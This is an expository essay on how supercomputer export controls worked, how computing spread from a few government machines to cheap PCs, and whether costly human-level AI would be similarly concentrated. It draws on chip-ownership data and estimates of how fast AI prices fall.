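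The weather service's Cray is better evidence that safeguards could work. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had tried to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles, but were turned away. Milhollin accepted that auditing could work for a computer that ran one forecasting program on one kind of data. He thought it would fail at a university, where many people would run different programs and weapons work could pass for ordinary physics, as at Serpukhov.

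### China's YH-1

In 1978 a military university in Changsha, China, began work on a machine modeled on the Cray-1. The machine, called the YH-1 or Galaxy-1, passed its official tests in 1983, seven years after the first Cray-1. Its successor, the Galaxy-2, which China's bomb designers had to travel to use, did not pass until 1992.

China could evidently build a supercomputer without American permission. But doing so took years and produced very few machines, so computing stayed scarce even for a top-priority program. Export controls were partly responsible, but China's electronics industry was also weak, and the government treated supercomputers mostly as basic research and spread the work over many institutes.

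American sales may later have done more than the controls to discourage Chinese manufacturers. By 1999 a House committee had found that American machines dominated the Chinese market and that China had no real supercomputer industry. This supports exporters' frequent argument that a country with access to good foreign computers has less reason to develop its own. The committee also found that Chinese engineers had recently assembled several fast machines from American chips. One of these machines may have reached 10,000 MTOPS.

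### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In 1996 the US government refused to let Hewlett-Packard and IBM sell supercomputers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had American supercomputers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold four to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, without a license. IBM machines had gone to Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory in Sarov. Diamond counts one IBM supercomputer, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16 IBM computers, possibly because they treated linked units differently.

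The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told the company that the computers were for environmental science, and admitted to "serious judgmental errors". The company could easily have checked. A directory published by the Commerce Department in 1995 listed the customer as a nuclear weapons design institute, and the institute's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. The episode was therefore mainly a failure to look up a customer. It also supports the Stanford study, because the machines ran at about 4,400 MTOPS, close to the speed that the study had classed as uncontrollable in 1995. Milhollin told Congress that the United States would probably not have known about the sales if Mikhailov had not boasted about them.

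Mikhailov also boasted that the computers were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. If that was even roughly true, the controls had kept Russia's bomb designers well behind for a long time. It took two years of negotiation to get Russia to agree to move the IBM machines out of the weapons laboratory. In October 1999 they went to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

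### The Cox Report on China

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the transfer of American technology to China. One chapter of its report, *High Performance Computers* (1999), estimates that China may have received 603 American computers above 2,000 MTOPS since 1996. More than two-thirds of these were exports planned for 1998, so the true number may have been lower. China resisted inspections after delivery until June 1998, when it agreed to visits that could confirm where a computer was but not what it was used for.

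In at least one clear diversion, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a license to a military research institute in Changsha in 1997. The institute sent it back that November. Johnston also cites reports that Chinese buyers had bought hundreds of machines just under the limit, at about 1,900 MTOPS, and made them faster by adding circuit boards, the kind of upgrade the Stanford study had warned about.

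The committee judged that China had been using fast computers for nuclear weapons work, but conceded that it had limited information about how China used them and that such machines were not necessary for designing warheads. It worried mainly that China, having agreed to stop nuclear tests, would use simulations to modify its weapons and keep them reliable.

The computing power needed to simulate a weapon depended on how much test data a country had. By the committee's figures, a country with plenty of data could simulate an advanced or aging weapon with 400 to 10,000 MTOPS. A country with none needed more than a million, about a hundred times the speed of the fastest machines the United States had licensed for China. So the 603 computers might have been very useful or nearly useless, depending on what China knew from its own tests and what it had stolen from American laboratories. The report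 gives good reason to think that the United States had lost track of the computers, but much less evidence that they improved a Chinese weapon.

### Did weapons designers need supercomputers?

Jack Worlton examined common beliefs about fast computers in *A Philosophy of Supercomputing* (1981), a lecture at a conference that the two American weapons laboratories sponsored. In 1990 he went further and argued, in the report *Some Myths About High Performance Computers and Their Role in the Design of Nuclear Weapons*, that weapons work did not depend on supercomputers.

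The early American and Chinese bomb programs largely support Worlton, because they managed with very little computing by the standards of 1990. By 1995 Goodman and his co-authors had concluded that it was no longer possible to control the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode. The same was true of some conventional weapons. Engineers designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the limit for military users in China.

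Milhollin agreed that a country could make its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer, but he thought supercomputers mattered for developing the lighter, more efficient warheads that came next, and the missiles to carry them. He argued that early designers had made up for weak computers with tests. The Department of Energy estimated that designing the high-explosive part took about 180 tests for a 1955 weapon, but fewer than five by 1990. The department had also used a Cray to correctly calculate the yield of the Manhattan Project's bomb in twenty minutes.

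The drop from 180 tests to five is strong evidence that computers saved American designers a lot of work, but weaker evidence of what a Cray would have done for India or Brazil. American programs drew on decades of nuclear test results, and the designers who reproduced the wartime bomb already knew the right answer. A country without such data could not check its simulations in the same way. Milhollin's argument is therefore most convincing for countries that had already run some nuclear tests, such as China and Russia. Worlton's is most convincing for a country trying to build its first bomb, the case that most worried many American politicians after the Gulf War.

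### How long did the controls hold rivals back?

If the controls kept any country from getting supercomputers for long, it was most likely the Soviet Union. Its most powerful mass-produced computer, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 million calculations a second. The Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976. The Soviet Union was therefore at least ten years behind, and it could not close the gap by smuggling in machines.

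The West's refusal to sell supercomputers was only part of the reason the Soviet Union lagged in computing. Soviet factories could not reliably mass-produce advanced chips, and the economic system was badly suited to developing complicated technology. Western limits on manufacturing equipment and know-how may have hurt more than the refusal to sell finished computers, as the Bucy panel would have predicted. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these causes.

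Soviet scientists also made do with the computers they had by putting a lot of effort into better mathematical models and more efficient programs. In their 1994 paper with Goodman, the Russian co-authors said that this had been very successful for the highest-priority uses. One of them, Ivan Sofronov, was head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, so he had reason to be proud of the record but was also in a good position to judge it.

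There is good evidence that the controls caused delays and extra cost. India lost about two years, China waited seven years for its own counterpart to the Cray-1, and the Soviet Union never caught up. There is also good evidence that a handful of machines were diverted in the 1990s. But none of these countries is known to have given up a weapon because it could not get a supercomputer.

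## How did scarce computers become common?

At the end of the Second World War, governments owned almost every large electronic computer in the world. Fifty years later, an office worker could buy a computer as fast as a Cray-1 supercomputer. Access widened as engineers built computers from designs that others had circulated, users who could not afford a machine got time on someone else's, and computing became cheaper by roughly a third every year. The fall in price mattered most, but it took about twenty years for ordinary buyers to be able to afford a supercomputer's speed.

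### How the design got out

The engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School began planning ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, before they had finished ENIAC. EDVAC was to be a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, as nearly all later computers do. Its users could then switch to a new problem by loading new instructions instead of moving cables.

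In the spring of 1945 John von Neumann wrote up the group's discussions as an unfinished "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". Sugimoto (2012), in *On the original copies of “First Draft of a Report”*, traces copies to the project's leaders in May and to the school's staff and government sponsors in June. Others reached scientists elsewhere in the United States and in Britain, including Max Newman and Alan Turing. Nobody has established how many copies there were.

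This openness was partly an accident. *The Computer as von Neumann Planned it* (Godfrey and Hendry, 1993) notes that the Moore School marked its own EDVAC design documents "confidential" and kept them private. Von Neumann's draft, however, passed informally from hand to hand. This also made the ideas in it hard to own, though J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the ENIAC work, wanted patents. In April 1947 government officials met them, von Neumann and others to sort out who had invented what (*Minutes of 1947 Patent Conference, Moore School of Electrical Engineering*, 1985). The Army's lawyers concluded that the draft counted as a publication, so it was too late to patent anything in it. Eckert and Mauchly's separate patent on ENIAC lasted until 1973, when a court struck it down after a trial in which the draft was important evidence.

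The Army and Navy then deliberately spread the knowledge. They sponsored 48 lectures at the Moore School in July and August 1946, which 28 people from 20 organizations attended, according to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures*. The school published the lectures in 1947 and 1948, though several speakers never handed in a text.

A capable engineer could build a computer after brief exposure to the draft and the lectures, as Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge did. The biography *Maurice Wilkes* recounts that he had a copy of the draft for one night and read it all because he could not photocopy it before giving it back. Travel delays made him miss all but the last two weeks of the lectures. On the five-day voyage home he sketched the logical structure of his own machine, EDSAC, which ran its first program in May 1949. By 1953 Cambridge was using it to teach Britain's first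 computer science course, according to the University of Cambridge's *EDSAC Blue Plaque Event Commemorative Booklet* (2026).

History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of Early Stored-Program Computers* gives the lectures much of the credit for machines like this. The draft probably mattered more to Wilkes, who decided to build a computer as soon as he read it. Neither the draft nor the lectures could supply a working memory, because the Moore School did not have one in 1946. The lectures also reached only 28 people. This route took computers from a few institutions to a few dozen, most of which already had money and good engineers.

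### Did secrecy cost Britain a computer industry?

Britain, by contrast, took most of its Colossus machines apart. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) reports that the design documents were burnt or otherwise destroyed. In September 1945 Tommy Flowers and his colleague William Chandler spent about six weeks touring American computer projects. They met von Neumann, Eckert and Mauchly, saw ENIAC and heard the plans for EDVAC. Randell found that they had to avoid any mention of Colossus throughout, so the Americans learned nothing from them in return.

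Brian Randell came across the story in 1970 while writing about an obscure Irish inventor. He asked Prime Minister Edward Heath to release the facts, but Heath refused, saying the wartime operation "still has important current implications". A new government released a few photographs and a short statement in 1975. Randell lectured on the subject the next year, with Mauchly in the audience.

The Yorkshire Post repeats a common claim that secrecy kept Britain from building a commercial industry on Colossus, while the United States built one on ENIAC. The philosopher Jack Copeland has suggested that the internet and the personal computer might have come a decade or more sooner if eight of the Colossus machines had been public from 1945.

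The machines themselves were a small loss, since the engineers had built them to attack one German cipher. Haigh and Priestley quote a June 1945 memo in which Newman, who knew them as well as anyone, asked for the tape readers and electronic counters to go to planned computer projects. He thought the counters had "little value as scrap" but were "of great value as they stand". The United States turned down the offer of a Colossus but was keen to have a Robinson, which was slower but more adaptable. British intelligence tried to adapt its two remaining Colossi to other work, with mixed success, and may have used one until about 1961.

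Losing the know-how would have been more serious, but people remembered much of it. Newman became professor of mathematics at Manchester in October 1945 and brought two Bletchley Park mathematicians, Jack Good and David Rees, with him. Officials let the physicist Douglas Hartree see the Colossi to win support for a computer at Manchester, and the Royal Society awarded Newman a grant in July 1946. Newman sent one of his two colleagues to the Moore School lectures, Rees according to Randell and Good according to the University of Manchester. Turing designed a stored-program computer for the National Physical Laboratory near London, and Chandler and another Colossus engineer later built a machine that drew on his design.

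In June 1948 the Manchester "Baby", a small experimental machine, became the first stored-program computer to run a program. The American EDVAC did not run until the early 1950s. Britain was therefore ahead of the United States in 1948, even though its wartime Colossus machines were still secret.

Historians disagree about how much the Baby owed to Bletchley Park. Its builders, Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, were engineers from Britain's wartime radar establishment. Their great contribution was a memory that stored data as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube. The older view treats the Baby as an engineers' project. *Manchester bees spiders and ants* quotes a local computer scientist who said in 2006 that Colossus was not "in the direct line leading to the modern computer". David Anderson argues for the mathematicians. His *Contested Histories* (2010) describes a single project that Newman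 conceived, led, funded and staffed. The best evidence for this is in his *Was the Manchester Baby conceived at Bletchley Park?* (2007), which quotes Williams admitting that neither he nor Kilburn knew the first thing about computers when they arrived. Newman explained the subject to them, which took "all of half an hour". In June 1947 Newman also gave Kilburn Good's block diagram of a computer.

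The claim that secrecy about Colossus held back British computing is weak whether or not the Manchester Baby descended from Colossus. If it didn't, hiding Colossus can't have held British computing back much. If it did, Newman and his colleagues passed on the influence of Colossus despite the secrecy.

Britain also had a computer industry, despite the belief that it never did. Ferranti delivered a commercial version of the Manchester computer in 1951, and the catering company J. Lyons began using a machine based on EDSAC for its own accounts the same year. *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980) has separate chapters on the various laboratories, defense computers, small computers and Elliott Brothers. Around 1970 the industry was strong enough that the Soviet Union was trying to buy ICL machines and the United States vetoed exports.

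Secrecy probably did some damage, because engineers outside a small circle could not learn from Colossus and Flowers could not cite it as proof that thousands of vacuum tubes would work together reliably. But the best-known story about Flowers, that he asked the Bank of England for a loan to build another machine like it, is very doubtful. SIGCIS's *Tommy Flowers*, a post on a mailing list for historians of computing, calls it "utterly absurd", partly because central banks do not make small business loans. Flowers went back to telephone work because his superior at the Post Office wanted him to, which had more to do with the state of the telephone network than with secrecy.

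American codebreakers also worked in secret, but several veterans of the Navy's codebreaking office helped found Engineering Research Associates. The company delivered a computer called Atlas to the Navy in 1950 and then sold a commercial version, the ERA 1101. A government could evidently keep a machine's purpose secret and still let its makers sell the design.

Britain's later decline needs another explanation. American firms had a much larger home market and far more military money, including the half-billion dollars that IBM earned from SAGE. The historian Mar Hicks blames the treatment of women, who had operated the wartime machines and then lost their place in the field. In Cadence's summary of the argument, Britain pushed out most of its trained staff, and the United States took the lead. Britain did waste these women's skills, but American employers discriminated against women too,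 so this alone is unlikely to explain the American lead.

### How fast did computing get cheaper?

The economist William Nordhaus has compared the speed and cost of 253 devices, from hand calculation to modern computers. He defined one unit of computing power as that of a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) found that performance by this measure had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since manual computing, depending on the standard used.

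Almost all of this came after 1940. In 1909 the Burroughs company boasted that its adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, puts the gain in efficiency over the whole century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold, or a little over 2 percent a year. From 1940 to 2001 computing power grew by an average of 55 percent a year, which is a tenfold increase about every five years.

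AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* similarly estimates that computing per dollar has grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s for simple instructions, or every 7.7 years for the floating-point arithmetic that scientists mostly use. It uses some of Nordhaus's data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation continued to fall quickly, but more slowly after the mid-2010s.

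The Cray-1 shows what these rates meant for a buyer. The comparison below uses theoretical peak speeds.

| Machine | Year | Years after the Cray-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 0 |
| Engineering workstations | Early 1993 | 17 |
| Desktop PC with a 200-megahertz Pentium | 1997 | 21 |

A few desktops may have matched the Cray's speed a year or so earlier. The PC probably took a little longer to match it on real scientific programs, because the Cray was unusually good at moving data in and out of memory.

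NCAR's Cray-1 cost $7.9 million, or about $21 million in 1997 money. If the PC cost $2,500, a fairly typical price, the same peak speed had become about 8,400 times cheaper. That is a fall of about 35 percent a year for 21 years, in the middle of the range of 25 to 45 percent a year that Nordhaus reports from recent studies of computer prices.

This fall came from outside the supercomputer industry. The PC descended from the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, which dates from 1971. The Apple I, a hobbyist's machine, came out in 1976, the same year as the Cray-1. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes the Californian "hardware hackers" of the time as people who loved technology but distrusted the big computers of IBM and the military. They wanted small, cheap machines that individuals could control.

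Military demand helped make computers common. In the early 1960s, the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, which gave manufacturers the practice they needed to bring prices down. IBM also helped, though less intentionally. It built its 1981 personal computer largely from other companies' parts, including an Intel processor, so rivals could buy the same parts and sell similar computers for less.

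Once millions of people were buying these chips, chip makers could spend more on improving them than any supercomputer company. By the early 1990s customers were buying about 500,000 workstations a year, according to Goodman and colleagues, and Intel was building its supercomputers from the same processors, memory and disks. Designs that had once passed from the largest machines to smaller ones were now also passing from smaller machines to the largest.

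### Sharing a computer

Many people got access in less than twenty-one years by sharing computers. A service bureau was a company that owned a computer and ran other firms' work on it for a fee. As a hypothetical example, a $3 million computer that runs for 4,000 hours a year over five years costs $150 an hour. A firm that needs ten hours a month for its payroll can pay $1,500 a month, plus a share of the bureau's staff costs and profit, instead of buying a $3 million computer. IBM ran the best-known bureau, which it had to move into a separate subsidiary after a 1956 antitrust settlement.

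A bureau's customers typically handed over a batch of data and came back for the results hours or days later. Time-sharing, which researchers at MIT demonstrated in 1961, let many people use one computer at once. Each user sat at a terminal, and the computer switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. This worked because people spend most of their time at a terminal thinking and typing. If 40 users each send a command every 30 seconds, and each command takes a tenth of a second to run, they need only 4 seconds of computing in every 30.

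A hundred operators could already share one SAGE computer, each at a screen, but they all used the same program. Time-sharing let each user write and run a different one. In 1964 Dartmouth College opened a time-sharing system to all its students and introduced BASIC, a programming language simple enough for beginners. General Electric, whose computers Dartmouth used, soon sold time-sharing to businesses over telephone lines.

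Unlike cheaper hardware, time-sharing could not increase the total amount of computing available. If each of those 40 users needs a full hour of calculation, the work takes 40 hours however the machine divides its time. Time-sharing worked very well for students, accountants and people correcting their programs, but it didn't help a physicist who needed a supercomputer for a week. It also left the owner in control of the machine.

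### The shortage in American universities

By the early 1980s, university scientists in the United States were complaining that they could not get access to the fastest computers. A panel led by the mathematician Peter Lax investigated the problem for the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university science. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) concluded that access to supercomputers was inadequate in every discipline.

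Access to supercomputers varied greatly by field. Fusion researchers, atmospheric scientists and aerodynamicists could use national facilities that a federal agency had built for them. Access was minimal in fields that paid for computing out of individual research grants, because no single grant could buy a supercomputer and nobody was responsible for pooling grants.

The NSF paid for university computing facilities until 1972. Around the same time, pressure from competitors and the Justice Department led IBM to stop giving universities generous discounts, so a policy intended to make the computer market fairer also made it harder for academics to get machines. Large computers then went mainly to the national laboratories.

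Most of the panel's members stood to benefit from more supercomputers, but they could point to some concrete results. Designers had used supercomputers to shape a wing section with 40 percent less drag than earlier experimental methods had produced, and the Boeing 767's wings were designed this way. But universities had few advanced computers, and some of them sat idle much of the time because researchers did not know how to use them and because of the way universities charged for them. More hardware would not have solved that problem, and the panel asked for training and software research as well as machines and a national network.

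The government responded quickly. In January 1983 a federal panel took up the question, with working groups on procurement, access and research, according to FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (March 1986) described a notable expansion of federal programs over the previous two years. The NSF set up five university centers, which trained users and let them work remotely. Kenneth Wilson, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had served on the Lax panel, ran the one at Cornell.

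Users now sent in proposals for other scientists to judge. They no longer needed to know someone at a weapons laboratory, as von Neumann had known Colonel Simon. Machine time was still scarce and a committee still allotted it, but any American researcher with a good case had a chance of getting some.

The centers did not end the shortage of computing power for the most demanding work. Soon after they opened, a Ford vice president told a conference at Cornell that the Cray was not good enough "by a factor of 100", according to The Scientist's *Industrial Giants Ask Researchers To Build Better Supercomputers*. The Lax panel had given the same factor for the improvement needed to design a whole aircraft.

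The centers' largest effect on ordinary users was indirect. The network that the NSF built to connect them became the backbone of the early internet, and in 1993 programmers at the Illinois center released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. *Retrospective on the Lax Report*, written more than forty years after the panel met, finds that networks and access have improved greatly, while training and the upkeep of scientific software still fall short.

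### Ding's argument: spreading matters more than being first

Lax and his colleagues worried about Japan, where Fujitsu, Hitachi and Nippon Electric had all developed supercomputers that seemed to match American ones. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), thinks that people with such fears focus on the wrong contest.

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use. Ding argues that the country that benefits most from such a technology is the one that spreads it most widely, because the gains come slowly, often over decades, and come from the whole economy rather than from the firms that make the technology. This differs from the common theory that a country gains power by being first in an important new industry and collecting the profits while its lead lasts. To spread a general-purpose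 technology, a country needs many competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors, and it needs close links between universities and industry.

Computing is one of the three historical cases in Ding's book. In the 1980s Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States as an economic power, but it did not. Ding argues that this was because American businesses of all sorts adopted computers faster, since American universities had set up computer science departments early and trained far more software engineers. Ding also uses statistics from a larger group of countries to test whether computers spread faster where this kind of training was better.

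Britain's experience fits the argument quite well. It had Colossus before the Americans had ENIAC, and the Manchester Baby before they had EDVAC, but neither lead lasted. Hicks's explanation, that Britain wasted the people who knew how to run computers, is an argument about how the use of computers spreads.

The Japanese case has other possible explanations. Japan's property and stock markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, and its banks spent years recovering, which would have slowed growth however many programmers the country had. The United States also still led in microprocessors and software, so a believer in the older theory could say that it won by leading the industries that turned out to matter. This is difficult to rule out with only three historical cases.

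Productivity figures also pose a problem for Ding's theory. Productivity growth slowed in many countries from the mid-2000s, but Coyle and Hampton show that computing kept getting cheaper at its usual pace for about another decade. Ding could fairly reply that cheap computers aren't necessarily put to good use. Nordhaus's price series supports this reply, since it leaves out software, networks and everything else that makes a processor useful. Still, the slowdown means that computers can spread widely without producing the growth that Ding's theory leads us to expect.

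The argument also applies only to economic power over several decades, not to secret uses such as codebreaking. Sharing Colossus widely in 1944 would have destroyed its value. A government can reasonably keep one use of computing to itself and still want computers in every office.

### Which route mattered most?

Falling prices did more than anything else to make computers common. Sharing expensive machines could not have done the same. If 1,000 people had split the cost of a Cray-1, each would have paid $21,000 in 1997 money, and with 100 of them using it at once, each would have had a hundredth of its speed. The $2,500 PC gave one person the full speed of a Cray-1.

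The other routes mattered earlier, and mostly to different people. Without von Neumann's draft and the Moore School lectures, stored-program computers would still have come, probably a year or two later, since Turing was capable of designing one alone and Eckert and Mauchly were trying to start a business. But they might have been patented, which could have kept prices high for much longer. Time-sharing and the NSF centers produced a generation of people who could program before they could afford a computer. Cheap machines would have been much less useful without these programmers.

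The original holders sometimes helped computers spread and sometimes hindered it. The American military sponsored the lectures and bought the first chips, but it also classified the EDVAC design. Britain kept its machines secret but let the people who understood them go to universities. After the 1970s the holders' wishes mattered less because millions of ordinary customers were paying for better chips, and a laboratory that could still decide who used its Cray had no control over who bought a PC.

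## Would costly human-level AI be concentrated in the same way?

A few organizations would probably control costly human-level AI at first, as they did early computers, because a few companies own most of the chips it would run on. It would probably spread faster than supercomputers did. By most estimates, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling much faster than the price of computing did, and anyone with enough hardware can copy a published model, whereas China took years to build its own counterpart to the Cray-1. The main reason to doubt this forecast is that AI might speed up AI research, which could let the first company with human-level AI extend its lead.

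### Who has the computing power?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

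The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable of their time, often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
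| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers were therefore using between 38 and 51 percent of the working total. AI computing was less concentrated than electronic computing had been in 1945, when governments owned almost all of it.

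Frontier labs may come to use most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a deliberately simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of that power and quadruple their supply every year while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent in five. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

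### Is AI easier or harder to monopolize?

The owner of a Cray-1 paid most of the cost before the machine did any useful work. An AI developer also pays a lot up front to train a model, but then pays again for every task the model does. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the cost per task could become much more important, because developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. If a model needs 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). A company that expected to launch with a million copies would have 10,000.

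High running costs might weaken the largest developers. When a product is expensive to create and almost free to supply, a few large firms tend to take the whole market, so a higher cost per customer should give smaller firms a better chance. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, also expects more companies at the frontier if training ever-larger models stops being the main source of progress. But chip ownership became more concentrated during 2024 and 2025, just as models that reason at length were becoming common. The cost of training at the frontier also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. High running costs make access more unequal among users, because whoever pays for more computing gets better answers.

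Early computers could also do fewer kinds of work than human-level AI could. Colossus lost its codebreaking value when Germany surrendered, but the owner of human-level AI could move it between jobs as needs changed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that this gives AI companies more scope for market power than any earlier kind of automation did, since most intellectual work would come to depend on their product and they could sell it worldwide from a few places. That seems right while chips are scarce. Over a longer period, AI's range of uses could weaken that market power, as happened with computers, because a product with millions of possible buyers attracts competitors. Carvalho accepts that the argument about market power depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders.

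Private ownership weakens concentration. The British government had no reason to sell time on Colossus, but AI companies need customers. OpenAI has around a billion users and used about half of its computing power to serve them in 2025. Companies even sell to their rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $15 billion a year to use the Memphis data center Colossus 1 (unrelated to the codebreaking machine) and part of its successor. But a company with human-level AI might earn more by using it than by selling it, and few companies can afford to compete. The industry's spending on chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, seven to eleven times what the whole SAGE system cost in today's money. Woodward and Rogoyski add that developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, and that if one failed, another company would probably buy it.

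Selling AI as an online service makes it easy to get but leaves the supplier in control. The Air Force had to wait 16 months for a SAGE computer, while a new customer can start using an AI model within minutes. The supplier can cut that customer off just as quickly. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. AI sold this way is more like time-sharing, where the computer's owner kept control, than like the personal computer.

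Copying weakens concentration more than any of these. The parameters of a trained model are numbers in a file, and developers of open-weight models publish that file for anyone to download. But users still need chips to run the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts models and algorithms, which people can easily share, with chips, which are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A university or a medium-sized company could get that many, but most individuals could not.

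### How far do open-weight models trail?

Epoch AI found in 2025 that open-weight models small enough to run on a gaming PC's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. That is a much shorter lag than the roughly 21 years it took a desktop computer to match the speed of a Cray-1, although benchmark scores are a looser measure of usefulness than processor speeds.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models on difficult science questions as of November 2025. Open-weight models gave the best value at low and medium prices, but most of the highest scores came from closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

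The gap is wider on some of the hardest tasks. In 2026, an open-weight model was good enough for someone who wanted an office assistant, but not for someone who needed the best available hacking ability. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with leading closed models on cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, the best closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than these results suggest.

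### When would an AI worker cost the same as a person?

Suppose the first human-level AI costs $1,000 for the amount of work that a person does in an hour for $50. That starting price is made up, but it isn't outlandish, since OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on a set of reasoning puzzles in 2024. If the price falls by a factor f each year, then after t years it is $1,000 divided by f^t. It reaches $50 when f^t = 20, which gives:

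t = ln(20) / ln(f)

Estimates of f vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 5 to 10 between April 2024 and November 2025, for models that offered the best value on tests of science, mathematics and programming. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Epoch AI reported a factor of 13 in September 2026. An earlier Epoch AI study found factors from 9 to 900, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) found that the price of a fixed level of capability fell by only about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of 1.7.

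| f | Price after one year | Years to parity | Comparable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $77 | 1.2 | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate |
| 10 | $100 | 1.3 | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end |
| 5 | $200 | 1.9 | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end |
| 3 | $333 | 2.7 | Better algorithms alone |
| 1.7 | $588 | 5.6 | Zhu |
| 1.5 | $667 | 7.4 | Computers since the 1940s |

If prices fall quickly, the rate of decline matters much more than the starting price. Starting at $10,000 an hour would delay parity by one year with f = 10, but by almost six years with f = 1.5.

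The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Zhu tracks the posted price per token (a word or piece of a word) of all models, adjusted for capability, while the other studies mostly track the cheapest way to reach a given test score. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest price in Zhu's data for a model of above-average capability fell by only 37 percent a year. The period also matters, because the whole decline in Zhu's main index came in 2025, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026.

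A cheap model can match an expensive one on a single science test without matching it at other work. An AI worker has to do a whole job, so the factors of 5 to 13 are probably too optimistic here. Zhu's measure of capability combines results from 64 benchmarks, but Zhu's figure may be too pessimistic because it is a price per token, and a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task had fallen. Roughly two to five years seems a reasonable guess for the $1,000 worker.

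### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out competition among buyers for chips, which can raise the price. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in 2026. If each year algorithms became three times as efficient and the price of chip time rose 30 percent, f would be 2.3 instead of 3, and parity would take 3.6 years instead of 2.7.

There might also be very few AI workers at first. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2.50 and an AI worker's whole price goes toward chips. A worker priced at $1,000 an hour needs 400 H100s, so all 16 million working chips at the end of 2025 could have run 40,000 of them. Because AI can work day and night, that is equivalent to about 170,000 people on 40-hour weeks. OpenAI's share would have run about 4,400 AI workers. If better algorithms brought the cost down to $50 an hour, the same world supply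 could run 800,000. Employers would want far more than that at $50, so they would bid the price up and keep it above $50 for some time after the cost had fallen to that level.

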